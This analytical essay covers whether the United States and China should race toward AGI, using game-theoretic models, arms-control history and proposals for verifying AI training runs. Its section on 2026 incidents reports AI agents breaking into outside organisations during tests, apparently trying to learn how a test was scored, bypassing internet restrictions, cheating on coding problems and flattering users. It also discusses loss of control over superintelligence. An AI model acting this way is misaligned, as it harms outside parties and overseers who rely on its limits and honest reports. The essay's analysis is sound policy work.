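A state that races alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it loses *c*. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

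Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. With a shared cost of 10, the expected payoffs are as follows, with State 1's payoff first in each pair:

| *c* = 10 | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **State 1 races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If a state's rival holds back, the state gets a payoff of 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

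With a shared cost of 30, the payoffs change:

| *c* = 30 | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **State 1 races** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

Now neither state wants to start a race, because a lone racer gets 46 instead of 60. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, since it gets 30 that way and only 14 by holding back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 16/*c*. That threshold is 53% when *c* is 30 and 16% when *c* is 100.

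The shared cost covers only the harm that haste adds, because any danger AGI would bring at the normal pace is the same whatever the two states choose. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, a threshold of 16 means racing is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.6 percentage points. A government could therefore think AGI extremely dangerous and still race if it believed that going slowly would make AGI hardly any safer.

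The value of *B* matters too. If the second state could copy the first and ended up with 70 instead of 20, the gain from racing alone would fall from 16 to 6. A shared loss of 10 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. When leads are short and copying is easy, states have less to gain from risking an accident.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks, one of the limits they acknowledge. If American officials instead put *c* at 10 and Chinese officials put it at 30, the United States would race whatever China did, and China, expecting this, would race as well. A single government that thinks haste is fairly safe can therefore draw both into a race.

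In a second version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the states can respond to each other in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, and each state holds back until the other races, then races for good. A state that cheats now gains only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the rival notices after one round, the gain from cheating falls from 16 to 1.6, so a shared loss of 10 is enough to deter it. If the rival takes ten rounds to notice, there is a 65% chance that AGI will have arrived by then, so the gain rises to about 10.4, which is more than the shared loss.

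These figures leave out what states earn before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues include those earnings and find that restraint is easier to sustain if states earn more in that period at a normal pace than at a fast one. That condition seems doubtful while customers pay for the newest models, and the earnings matter more the further away AGI is.

### When two racers are more dangerous than one

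Abraham and colleagues also assume that one racing state creates as much danger as two. Their model applies the full penalty to both states even if the cautious one gets to AGI first. Holding back against a racing rival therefore never makes anyone safer in the model, and racing is always the better response. They list the fixed penalty among the model's limits. The illustration below, which is not part of their model, lets the penalty vary.

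Suppose both states lose *c*₁ if one races and *c*₂ if both do, and the other numbers stay the same. If its rival holds back, a state gets 60 by holding back too and 76 − *c*₁ by racing, so it should race if *c*₁ is below 16. If its rival races, it gets 44 − *c*₁ by holding back and 60 − *c*₂ by racing, so it should hold back if *c*₂ − *c*₁ is above 16.

| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races | Game |
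|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 30 | Hold back | Race | Coordination game |
| 10 | 60 | Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| 20 | 40 | Hold back | Hold back | No reason to race |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. With costs of 10 and 60, a state gets 66 if it is the only racer, 34 if its rival is, and 0 if both race. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what, and the worst outcome follows if both succeed. Unlike in a coordination game, trusting a rival to hold back is a reason to race, and a state should do so if it is more than 85% sure that its rival will hold back. Abraham and colleagues mention chicken in an appendix but consider it unrealistic for AGI, because in their version the slower state would have to be the more likely winner.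 Chicken arises much more easily if two racers can be more dangerous than one.

With costs of 20 and 40, a state does better by holding back, whether or not its rival races. If its rival races, it gets 24 by holding back and 20 by racing too. Racing would fail Glaser's test even without an arms control agreement. A government might still find it hard to hold back while its rival races, because 24 is far less than the 60 it would get if neither raced, and voters could see that the rival was ahead.

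The kind of danger partly determines which of these games the United States and China are in. If each racing programme has its own 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, then *c*₁ is 20 and *c*₂ is just under 40, so neither country should race. If each has a 1% chance, *c*₁ is 10 and *c*₂ is about 20, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. When accidents are independent, the second racer adds almost as much danger as the first, so a coordination game or chicken can arise only in a narrow range of cases.

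If the worst outcome is instead a leak of something anyone can copy, such as a design for a new pathogen, a second reckless state may add little danger, which suggests a coordination game. A "flash war," which Brundage describes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would need two reckless states. Automated forces on both sides would respond to each other so fast that a conflict could escalate before any leader understood it, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010. If flash war is the main worry, *c*₂ may be many times *c*₁, and the closest match is the game of chicken.

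### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that the case for racing undermines itself. They adopt its advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous for three reasons.

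One danger is war. A state may attack a rival that is close to building superintelligence if it expects to be defenceless against it. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid this risk in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then they would not be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that needs huge data centres is hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but only if the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Protecting its work from spies also carries a risk for the leader, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing it have more reason to attack.

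The second danger is loss of control. A system strong enough to defeat any army would threaten its own country if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals would copy or interrupt slow progress. Methods for controlling one generation of systems might not work on the next, and developers would have little time to find new ones.

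Finally, whoever controlled the system would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones. A company, a project leader or part of the security services might be able to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect, especially if the project had been fast and secret.

They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game, and that states will race only if they expect others to. The three dangers alone don't establish this, because a decisive advantage makes losing much worse as well as making haste more dangerous. In the RAND model, where someone is sure to build AGI, a state that considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe has a 50% chance of avoiding defeat if both sides hold back. If it alone races, that chance rises to 70%, provided no catastrophe occurs. The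 state would do better by racing unless haste added more than about 29 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman reach a different answer from the RAND model largely because they mean something different by restraint. In the RAND model, a state that holds back still builds AGI at a normal pace. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so both states can avoid all the dangers the paper describes. If that is possible, their argument is strong. But if someone will build it anyway, those dangers would partly remain at any speed, and a state has to ask how much worse haste would make them.

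Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which they treat as equally bad. They accept that a state acting on realist principles would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Yet they also argue that verification need not be close to perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They illustrate this with a trust dilemma in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) On those numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too, compared with 90% in the first example.

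The conclusion also depends on the assumption that states want only security. In the same example, suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 and winning would bring some gain beyond safety. A state with a 10% chance of losing control would build even if it were sure that its rival would not, as long as it valued winning at more than about 11. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of racing describe the United States as defending itself. But these advocates usually describe China as a state that would use its lead to dominate others, and a government that shares this view does not see its rival as the security-seeking state the paper assumes.

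The danger to democracy gives the United States and China unequal reasons to stop. American officials who value checks and balances should count it as a reason not to build the AI system. A Chinese leader might not, though he would have reason to fear whoever in his own government ran the system. Some people in Washington would not either, because the people most likely to control the system may also be advising on whether to build it.

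### Close races and well-informed rivals

The idea of a race in which competitors neglect safety goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It describes several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The danger grows when there are more teams or they are more hostile to one another, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, according to the abstract, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other.

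This model assumes the best-performing team always wins, but research involves a good deal of luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues built a more realistic version that includes it. In their version, two states start with different levels of capability, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the more performance it gave up, the lower the chance of a disaster, which would be equally bad for both states. How much each state minds losing depends on their "enmity".

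The danger of the race depends heavily on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how reliably a small advantage in performance wins. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by neglecting safety because luck may decide the race, but when it is high, neglecting safety slightly can be enough to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American and British leaders believed that extra effort would get them the bomb sooner.

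Information about rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If a state knows it is far behind, it may give up trying to win, and both sides can be careful. If two states know they are nearly level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both may keep cutting safety. When capabilities are secret, much of the risk comes from weak states that suspect they are behind and gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In one set of numbers, secrecy becomes safer once a state that gives up a tenth of its possible safety effort raises its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 65%.

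False information can be dangerous too. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would decide they could not catch up. The United States could not check the claim, feared it was behind, and built faster. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

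This complicates Kreps's case for a fast, visible approach to AGI. Researchers in both countries can already compare many of their AI models, so Washington and Beijing know that the race is close. If progress depends mostly on computing power that states can buy, the race may also be fairly decisive, and openness between near-equals would encourage both to take less care. But secrecy about a wide gap could be just as bad, because a state that underestimated its rival's lead might gamble on catching up. The model treats capabilities as fixed and lets each state choose only once, so it cannot show whether openness would help two governments reach an agreement.

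Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both the winner's use of the finished technology and the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each gives up performance for safety that depends partly on the other state.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some advocates of racing accept all these dangers and think they are a reason to race harder. Aschenbrenner hopes a long lead would let the leader stop and check its systems.

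Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports part of this. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, each state knows the other's capability, and each considers defeat as bad as disaster, the leader uses its entire lead for safety. If perfect safety requires giving up 1 unit of capability, a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. A state with no lead takes no precautions. If the states were less hostile and considered defeat only half as bad as disaster, the same lead would give a 60% chance.

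Companies seem to reason this way too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That suggests a close race makes developers less willing to stop, but it does not show that a leader with plenty of time would use that time to improve safety.

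In the models, one state has a lead from the start. A state that has to race to get a lead may do so by skipping safety work that it plans to do later. In the earlier example of copying, a leader that hurried saved six months, but its lead grew by six months, three or none, depending on how much its rival gained from copying. Suppose the leader saved the six months by skipping safety work. If the rival copied nothing, the leader could do that work at the end, in the time it had gained. Otherwise it would have gained only three months, or none, in which to do six months of work.

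Advocates of acceleration have two good replies. Safety work on a nearly finished system may be worth more than the same work on an earlier one, because researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. A leader may also speed up by spending more on chips and staff, without taking time from safety work. But if the aim is more time for safety work, guarding secrets and restricting chip sales serve it more directly than acceleration does.

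A long lead may also make the rival more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A hostile state that is behind but still has a chance may decide that it can win only by being reckless. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, it might attack instead.

Even if the leading country wants to stop, it needs to know how far ahead it is. Estimates of the American lead over China vary so much that a six-month pause could leave the United States comfortably ahead or let China overtake it.

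### How much danger haste adds

None of these models shows how large *c* is. The best evidence would be a comparison of similar developers under more and less competitive pressure, but nobody has one. Writing in 2025, Brundage noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This is fairly strong evidence, because the companies were describing their own response to competition.

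Brundage also looked at how long outsiders had to test new models before release. Companies reported periods of a few days to a few weeks, although some had held models back for many months about two years earlier. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and Anthropic's programming tool reportedly cheated on coding problems. These faults are weaker evidence than the policies, since firms under little pressure also release faulty software, and a product with far more users will reveal more faults.

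Security may suffer too. Brundage cites an estimate by RAND researchers that the leading companies were years away from keeping out the most capable state hackers, although the companies expected to have extremely powerful systems before then. A state that neglects security in order to race worsens both sides of the RAND comparison. It raises *c*, since criminals or a less careful government could steal a model, and it lowers the value of being first, because the rival may get the same system.

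In 2026 AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, caused several serious incidents. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

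Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. A malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, and the company paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

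These incidents show that leading developers can lose control of their systems, at least briefly, and that this can harm outsiders during training and tests, well before anyone has won the race. This fits the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in which the loser's tests also add to the risk. Because two companies failed in similar ways within months of each other, the problem is unlikely to be limited to one careless firm.

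They do not show that racing was the cause. Hurried staff are more likely to set up a test wrongly, but people make such mistakes without a rival too, and a careful developer would also want to test its agents' hacking skills. To blame racing, an investigator would have to find a precaution that the company knew about and skipped to save time. Both companies are American, so any pressure on them may have come as much from each other as from China. The damage was tiny compared with the catastrophes that *c* is meant to represent, and small accidents are a poor guide to the odds of very large ones.

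The companies' response is also evidence about incentives. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Competition did not force it to continue. But two weeks is a small part of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI paused after an accident. Its decision is weak evidence of whether a company or a government would accept a six-month delay to prevent one.

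The incidents may affect the race more by changing what governments believe. Officials in Beijing and Washington could both read about the American accidents, so both may now estimate *c* to be higher than before. If one country kept an accident secret, only its own estimate would rise, and its rival would still think rushing was safe.

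## Whether mutual restraint is available

Two rivals are often better off if both hold back than if both race. In that case, racing is a state's best option only if mutual restraint is unavailable. Governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of the world's output, and part of that only offset what other governments spent. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to save this money.

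### Why a state may refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states fail to agree on arms limits, can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting the other side look. In their model, one state may arm while the other watches it with spies and satellites, and also with inspectors if the first state admits them. If inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The other side would detect cheating at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

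Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also see its defences and other weapons, and that information would be useful in an attack. Monitoring therefore has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and the states race even though both would prefer a deal.

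Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 by cheating successfully and lose 20 if the other side caught it. Cheating has no expected gain if the chance of detection is at least 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. Spies and satellites alone would catch 30% of cheats. Inspections can catch more, but each extra ten percentage points reveals military information, a loss of 2 to the inspected state. If the agreement is worth 8 to that state, it stops being worthwhile once inspections have added more than 40 points. Mutual restraint is therefore possible only if the chance of detection is between 60% and 70%.

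| Case (invented figures) | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 70% | Agreement with inspections |
| Inspections reveal twice as much | 60% | 50% | No agreement |
| Successful cheating gains 80 | 80% | 70% | No agreement |
| Satellites alone catch 65% | 60% | No inspections needed | Agreement without inspections |

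Only one state in the model can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

The paper's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those weapons also protected Saddam Hussein's life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Most of the obstruction took place at that office's sites and at Saddam's palaces. American officials concluded that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses inspections may therefore be protecting something other than weapons.

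Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They solved the problem with a sensor at a single factory that would show only whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type.

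Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though this problem may not have caused all of it, since states had other reasons to arm. The model also assumes that both sides know how a race or a war would probably turn out. In Kydd's model of a territorial dispute, states race because they disagree about the likely outcome, and inspectors who only count weapons might not resolve that disagreement. The United States and China could have both problems, because estimates of the American lead in AI vary widely.

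### Restraint without a treaty

States can also stop racing without a signed agreement. George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), describe tacit bargaining, in which one side holds back and keeps doing so only if the other follows. This depends on repeated play, as in the second version of the RAND model, and it breaks down if either side misreads what the other is doing.

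In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. Each could detect most of the others' explosions, so the pause lasted almost three years. But nobody could see the Soviet Union preparing to resume, and from September 1961 it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. A pause in training large AI models would have a similar weakness. A government might be able to confirm that a rival's data centre had stopped a particular training run, while the rival went on collecting chips, data and better methods for the next one.

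### Whether racing brings a rival to the table

Advocates sometimes say that racing is the way to get an agreement, because a rival will not bargain until it expects to lose. The naval treaty of 1922 is a good test of this claim. Congress had approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers in 1916, and Japan planned eight of each. By 1921 the Japanese navy was taking nearly a third of its government's budget. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 capital ships. Fifteen were still under construction, and the United States had already spent more than $300 million on them. The resulting treaty fixed American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

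The American programme did give Japan a reason to bargain. Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, believed that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. But Congress had become reluctant to pay for the programme, so some of the ships Hughes offered to give up might never have been built. He also knew how far he could push, because American codebreakers had read a cable showing that Tokyo would accept 60% of American tonnage, even though its delegates were still asking for 70%.

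The agreement needed no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. The agreement held back the building of large warships for over a decade. But the powers shifted some of their rivalry to cruisers, and many Japanese officers resented their navy's lower ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

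The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences followed a similar course. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected such limits because he saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people. In June 1968 the Senate voted to fund an American system, and within days Moscow said it was ready to talk. President Nixon then argued that he needed the system to bargain with, and in August 1969 it survived in the Senate by one vote. The treaty allowed each side two sites, which the two governments later cut to one. The United States spent about $6 billion on its programme and shut its only site within months of completing it.

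The timing suggests that the votes mattered, but by 1968 the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in numbers of missiles, so it could negotiate as an equal. By then, satellites could watch the huge radars that a missile defence needs. The competition did lasting harm beyond the money spent, because the treaty came too late to stop missiles with several warheads.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had aims in arms control beyond ending the arms race. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint global dominance. A rival that joins an agreement may therefore still be competing, and it will look closely at whose advantage the limits preserve.

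Treaties that followed buildups are also a biased sample, because they leave out cases like Britain's, which outbuilt Germany before 1914 and never got a treaty. A buildup's value as a bargaining tool depends on how much it raises the chance of agreement. In the earlier invented example, an agreement was worth 6 more than an arms race. A buildup that meant a loss of 2, and that the state scrapped afterwards, would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of agreement by more than 33 percentage points. If the buildup also carried a 1% risk of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, its total expected loss would be 12, and no increase in the chance of agreement could justify it.

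That second calculation is the better guide to AI if the main danger lies in building the system. Hughes could scrap his unfinished battleships, but a state that races to a dangerous AI model runs much of the risk before it has anything to trade. It can delete the model, but its researchers will still know how they made it. Withholding chips to apply pressure avoids some of these problems, since it does not require anyone to race. But that pressure may weaken over time. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China is ordering few of the American chips it can still buy while it tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

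### The dead zone

A state that wanted to bargain over AI would still have to decide what to limit. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. A program that plans deliveries could also plan military supply, and a cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles. Inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and records of how each system works in practice, which would expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

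Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries accepted its inspectors partly because a visitor to a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. AI is not separate from a country's other military capabilities in this way, so inspecting it could reveal them too.

One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Its members would mark military systems cryptographically, run them on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to trace. They would audit one another and refuse military AI to countries that did not follow the rules. Governments have created such differences before without meaning to. In the 1960s the superpowers launched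 satellites and warheads from similar sites. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from markets. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. It began partly to keep competition between nuclear exporters fair, and later worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The group kept India out of the trade in sensitive technology until 2008.

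The proposal has two large gaps. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off a military system and call it civilian, and catching it would take the intrusive audits that Vaynman and Volpe say states will not accept. The cartel would also do little to slow anyone down, since members could build military AI as fast as they liked as long as they labelled it. Its main benefit would be to keep later limits possible.

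Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel depends on three conditions. Members must not be able to hide an advantage for long, a hidden advantage must not be large or quick to use, and being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its rivals. These conditions would not hold in the world Aschenbrenner describes, where a lead of a few months is decisive. The cartel would fail in that world, though a state has less reason to race if he is wrong about it.

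### Checking large training runs

The dead-zone argument is much weaker against a limit that treats military and civilian systems the same way. If two states agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size, inspectors would not have to work out what the model was for. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans that differ in this way. A ban on producing nuclear material is fairly easy to check because the plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning the material into a bomb is harder to check because the job is small and could take place on many military bases. The largest training runs look more like producing the material, and using a finished model for war looks more like building the bomb.

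Large AI training runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare a sample of chips with the developer's records. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 50,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 60 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50,000 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the country uses only 5,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%, but the run takes ten times as long. That gives inspectors time for ten rounds of checks, which bring the chance back to 95%.

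Electricity use is a rougher check. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 50,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid records. Power use on that scale shows that a large computing site exists, but a site training a new model can draw as much power as one answering customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent layers of verification that could overlap, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker.

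METR's 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can examine an AI system's behavior closely without the company publishing the model. But investigating a known accident is much easier than finding a project that a government is trying to hide.

Random checks also miss chips that nobody has declared. The alleged diversion of Supermicro's servers to China suggests that even the United States, which designs most of the chips, doesn't know where they all are. A fixed limit on computing would also become less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, a training run that takes 50,000 chips now would take about 5,600 in two years. The limit would have to keep falling, and would eventually cover ordinary business computing.

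Each government would also distrust a monitoring device made by the other. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off, and Washington would be just as wary of a device made by Huawei. A device that both sides had designed and taken apart could do for AI what the factory sensor did for missiles in 1987, but building one would take years.

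Detection is useful only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research group, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. History supports this only in part. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Washington complained for years, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Over the same period the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that did not provide for inspections, and Western governments had little proof of it until scientists defected. Data centres, like the radar, can be seen by satellite, but improvements in algorithms are harder to detect, as the weapons programme was.

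### Where restraint stood in December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced that the talks would continue by November and that the two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council published almost the same text the next day (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

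After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI "under human control". Bessent's version goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike.

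Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Verification would be very hard because, from outside, a strike that an officer chose looks the same as one that a machine chose and an officer approved a second later. A state could not safely plan its defences assuming that its rival was keeping this promise.

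The incident channel is more useful, because both governments gain from it even if they distrust each other. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, an early warning could prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't limit either country's research, and it carries only what a government chooses to report, so a lack of reports wouldn't prove that nothing had happened.

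American companies have done more to slow down than either government has. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were unilateral responses to failures in its own systems, and other countries have only its account of what it stopped. Amodei also proposed in his September essay that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The evaluators could make this reciprocal promise between two American competitors partly verifiable, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe them.

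Amodei's second essay, in November, called for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on models that fail safety requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Trump has preferred voluntary safeguards. Six companies agreed to accept outside audits under the White House accord of 29 September. On 3 December they set deadlines of the end of the year for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord covers how companies control their models but does not limit how fast they improve them.

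| Step | Unilateral or reciprocal | What a rival government could verify |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Unilateral | Very little |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Reciprocal between the two companies | Something, if it trusts the evaluators |
| White House accord | Shared by six American companies | Little without access to the auditors' findings |
| US–China incident channel | Reciprocal | Only the incidents that the other side reports |
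| Human control of military AI | Reciprocal, by the American account | Nothing yet |

Washington has refused to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent treats military safeguards as separate from the race, in which he says "we must stay ahead". On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

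Public opinion could change this, just as reluctance in Congress helped bring about the 1921 conference. In an AP-NORC survey from late September, cited by IBTimes UK, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly. But Hughes opened the 1921 conference by saying how many ships the United States would give up, whereas the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no model, chip or training run that either president offered to give up. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
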